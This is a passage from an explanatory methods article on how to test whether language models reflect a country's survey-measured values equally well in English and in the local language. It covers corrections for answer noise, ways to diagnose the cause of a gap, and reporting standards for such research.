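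The reliability has to describe the same kind of answer as the score, which here is an average of five. Eriksson and colleagues also asked every question five times. They correlated the average of the first two answers with the average of the next two, then used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of all five:

reliability of five answers = 2.5 × *r* / (1 + 1.5 × *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two pairs, and 2.5 is five divided by two. In A's language *r* is 0.33, which gives a reliability of 0.55. If the researcher used 0.33 instead, the corrected correlation would be 0.70, and the model would seem to predict A's answers much better in A's language than in English.

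Fixed settings can hide all the noise. Nguyen and Ahmad ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on settings that gave the same answer in every repeat, so they treat their noise estimate for that model as a minimum. With such settings, the reliability in A's language would appear to be 1, and the correction would leave the 0.40 unchanged.

The corrected gap of 0.01 is also uncertain. With 100 questions, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.19 to 0.21, assuming that the model's English and local-language answers correlate at 0.70. Noise is enough to explain A's gap, but the interval doesn't rule out a real gap as large as B's. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, shows that the usual interval for a corrected correlation can be too narrow because it treats the reliability as exactly known. A researcher who has the raw answers can resample the questions many times and repeat the whole calculation,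 including the reliability estimate, for each sample.

Asking each question 20 times would test the correction. If the errors are random, the reliability in A's language should rise to 0.83, and the uncorrected correlations should be about 0.54 in English and 0.49 in A's language. If the uncorrected correlation in A's language stays near 0.40, something other than random error is keeping it down. The extra answers would also narrow the interval around the corrected gap to about ±0.09.

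The correction shows that the answers are noisy but doesn't identify the cause, which could be poor proficiency or a confusing translation. Poor proficiency is more likely, because the model also does 21 points worse on culture-neutral questions in A's language. The model seems to describe A's people in about the same way in both languages, but its answer to any single question is still less dependable in A's language.

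Equal scores don't show that a model matches people's values well. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), LLaMA-3.1-8B-Base gave the most consistent answers across languages but was among the worst models at matching people's values. The paper attributes this to the model ignoring the language cue.

### Country B: most of the gap stays

For B, the corrected correlations are 0.50/√0.90 = 0.53 and 0.30/√0.80 = 0.34. The gap is still 0.19, with an interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.35 under the same assumptions, so its size is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

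On culture-neutral questions, the model scores only three points lower in B's language. With 1,000 such questions, the margin of error is about three points, so the true loss is unlikely to be much above six. The researcher can't subtract percentage points from a gap in correlations, but she can estimate how much misreading would produce the gap. The correction has already removed the effect of random guesses, so to lower the correlation from 0.53 to 0.34, the model would have to answer about 18 of the 100 survey questions backwards every time. A model that loses only three points is unlikely to misread that many, so a lack of skill in B's language is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

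Suppose the model also passes comprehension items about the survey's scale, which the neutral questions don't cover.

A general lack of knowledge about B doesn't explain the gap either, because it would lower the English score as well. The three remaining explanations are a faulty translation, knowledge that the model can't retrieve in B's language, and a language cue that shifts its answers toward a different group of people.

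The researcher commissions an independent second translation. Suppose the corrected correlation rises from 0.34 to 0.36 with the new text. The official wording then explains little of the gap, unless both versions contain the same mistakes. If the correlation had risen to 0.50, she would suspect the official wording and look for the questions responsible.

She then turns to country C, a larger neighbour that shares B's language and used the same questionnaire. She asks the model about C in English and in the shared language, and compares its answers about the two countries. Their differences can be mostly noise even when each set of answers is fairly reliable. If both sets are equally reliable and vary by similar amounts, a standard formula gives the reliability of the differences:

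reliability of the differences = (reliability − correlation between the countries) / (1 − correlation between the countries)

| Invented results | Reliability for each country | Correlation between answers about B and C | Reliability of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Shared language | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.09 |

In the language B and C share, the model's answers for the two countries differ by little more than noise. In English, the differences between its answers correlate at 0.45 with those in the surveys. The model therefore has some information about how B differs from C but barely uses it in their shared language.

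Real models can behave similarly. *The Alignment Veto* found that 66.5% of questions in Arabic received identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries, compared with 46.5% of those in English.

Suppose that when the prompt names B in the shared language, the model's answers correlate at 0.30 with B's survey and 0.47 with C's, while its English answers about B correlate at 0.50 with B's survey and 0.40 with C's. The shared language then seems to make the model express C's values rather than B's. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes that a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, rural Oaxaca or Buenos Aires, and that without more context, the language becomes the default source of cultural information. Here the prompt does give context by naming B, but the name has too little influence on the answers.

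The best-supported verdict for B is that the prompt's language cued the wrong population. If the answers had matched Americans best instead, the model would more likely be giving its default answers because the prompt failed to elicit its knowledge of B. The researcher can test this verdict by adding details to the prompt that distinguish B from C, such as B's capital and currency. If the score recovers, B's users need a more explicit prompt, and general training in their language is unlikely to help much.

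### What different patterns support

In this table, "English" and "local language" refer to prompts that name the country.

| Pattern of results | Best-supported explanation | Check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes after the correction for noise, and neutral scores are much lower in the local language | Poor proficiency | Whether native speakers find the questionnaire clear |
| The gap survives the correction, and the model often fails items about the scale or negation in the local language | Poor proficiency, with consistent misreading | Whether those items are translated correctly |
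| Scores are low in both languages, the answers are reliable, and the model can't tell the country from a neighbour in either language | Missing cultural knowledge | Whether a different prompt brings out the knowledge |
| The English score is higher, neutral scores are similar, and local-language answers match another country with the same language better | A language cue pointing to the wrong population | Whether English answers also match that country better |
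| A second translation brings the local score close to the English one | Faulty translation | Whether a few questions account for the change |
| Reliability is very low, too few questions have usable replies in both languages, or the interval includes both no gap and a large one | No verdict | Whether more answers or questions would help |

Low reliability rules out a verdict because it makes the correction unstable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* illustrates this with simulated tests of how well people suppress an automatic response. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though no correlation can exceed 1. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) recommends measuring how much of a model's answers comes from the prompt's wording before making claims about psychology. That measurement may show that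 the setup can't yet support the intended conclusion, and a researcher comparing cultures should be willing to report such a result.

Even with good data, we can't always tell why a model scores badly on a country. If it does badly with every prompt we try, we still can't be certain that it lacks the knowledge, because a better prompt might bring it out.

Poor proficiency and missing knowledge are also hard to separate when the English score is low and the local-language score is even lower. The model may have little knowledge of the country, or its knowledge may come from local-language texts that it processes poorly. A training experiment like the one proposed for LLaMA-2 would help distinguish these explanations.

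Even if the first translation was correct, a model may score higher with a second one because it has shorter sentences, which are easier to process with weak proficiency in the language. If native speakers understood the first version easily, the model's proficiency is at least part of the problem.

The verdict for B also depends on C having distinctive values. If people in C answered much like Americans, a model that tailored its answers to C would give nearly the same replies as one that fell back on its usual answers.

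### What researchers should disclose

General reporting standards don't cover all of this. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, set out 14 items that won broad support from a panel of specialists. They include the exact version of the model, the prompts, the number of runs and any filtering of replies, but none asks for results by language. A paper could therefore complete the checklist and still leave readers unable to tell whether weak language skill produced its findings. For that, they also need the following:

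- The source of the wording in each language, every change to it, and the exact prompts. *Social Bias or Social Desirability* (2026), which gave the same survey experiment to people and models, used the human survey's wording and language and lists its two exceptions. The researchers didn't tell the models how many descriptions they would rate, and they added an instruction to reply only with a number.
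- The number of unusable replies in each language, with the reasons. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* obtained 3,711 usable responses out of 3,720 planned and reports the missing ones by model and language. Eight were missing because Mistral Large's service kept returning errors about usage limits, which has nothing to do with the model's French or Spanish.
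- The reliability in each language, the number of repeats, the sampling settings, and whether the figure describes a single answer or an average. Nguyen and Ahmad recorded the noise as undefined when a model gave fewer than two valid replies to a question, so that a model that refused to answer wouldn't look perfectly consistent.
- The results in both languages with the country named, before and after the correction for noise, alongside the scores on culture-neutral questions. Readers who distrust the correction can then judge the raw figures for themselves.
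- The models left out, the rule for excluding them, and whatever scores they received. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) asks social scientists to summarize any significant attempts with other models, prompts and settings, which would also reveal whether a researcher had tried several versions and published the most striking one.
- The uncertainty of the gap itself, as well as of each score. In the example, B's corrected correlations have intervals of roughly 0.37 to 0.68 in English and 0.14 to 0.54 in the local language. These overlap, which might suggest that the gap could easily be chance. But both scores come from the same questions, so much of their error is shared, and the interval for the gap excludes zero.
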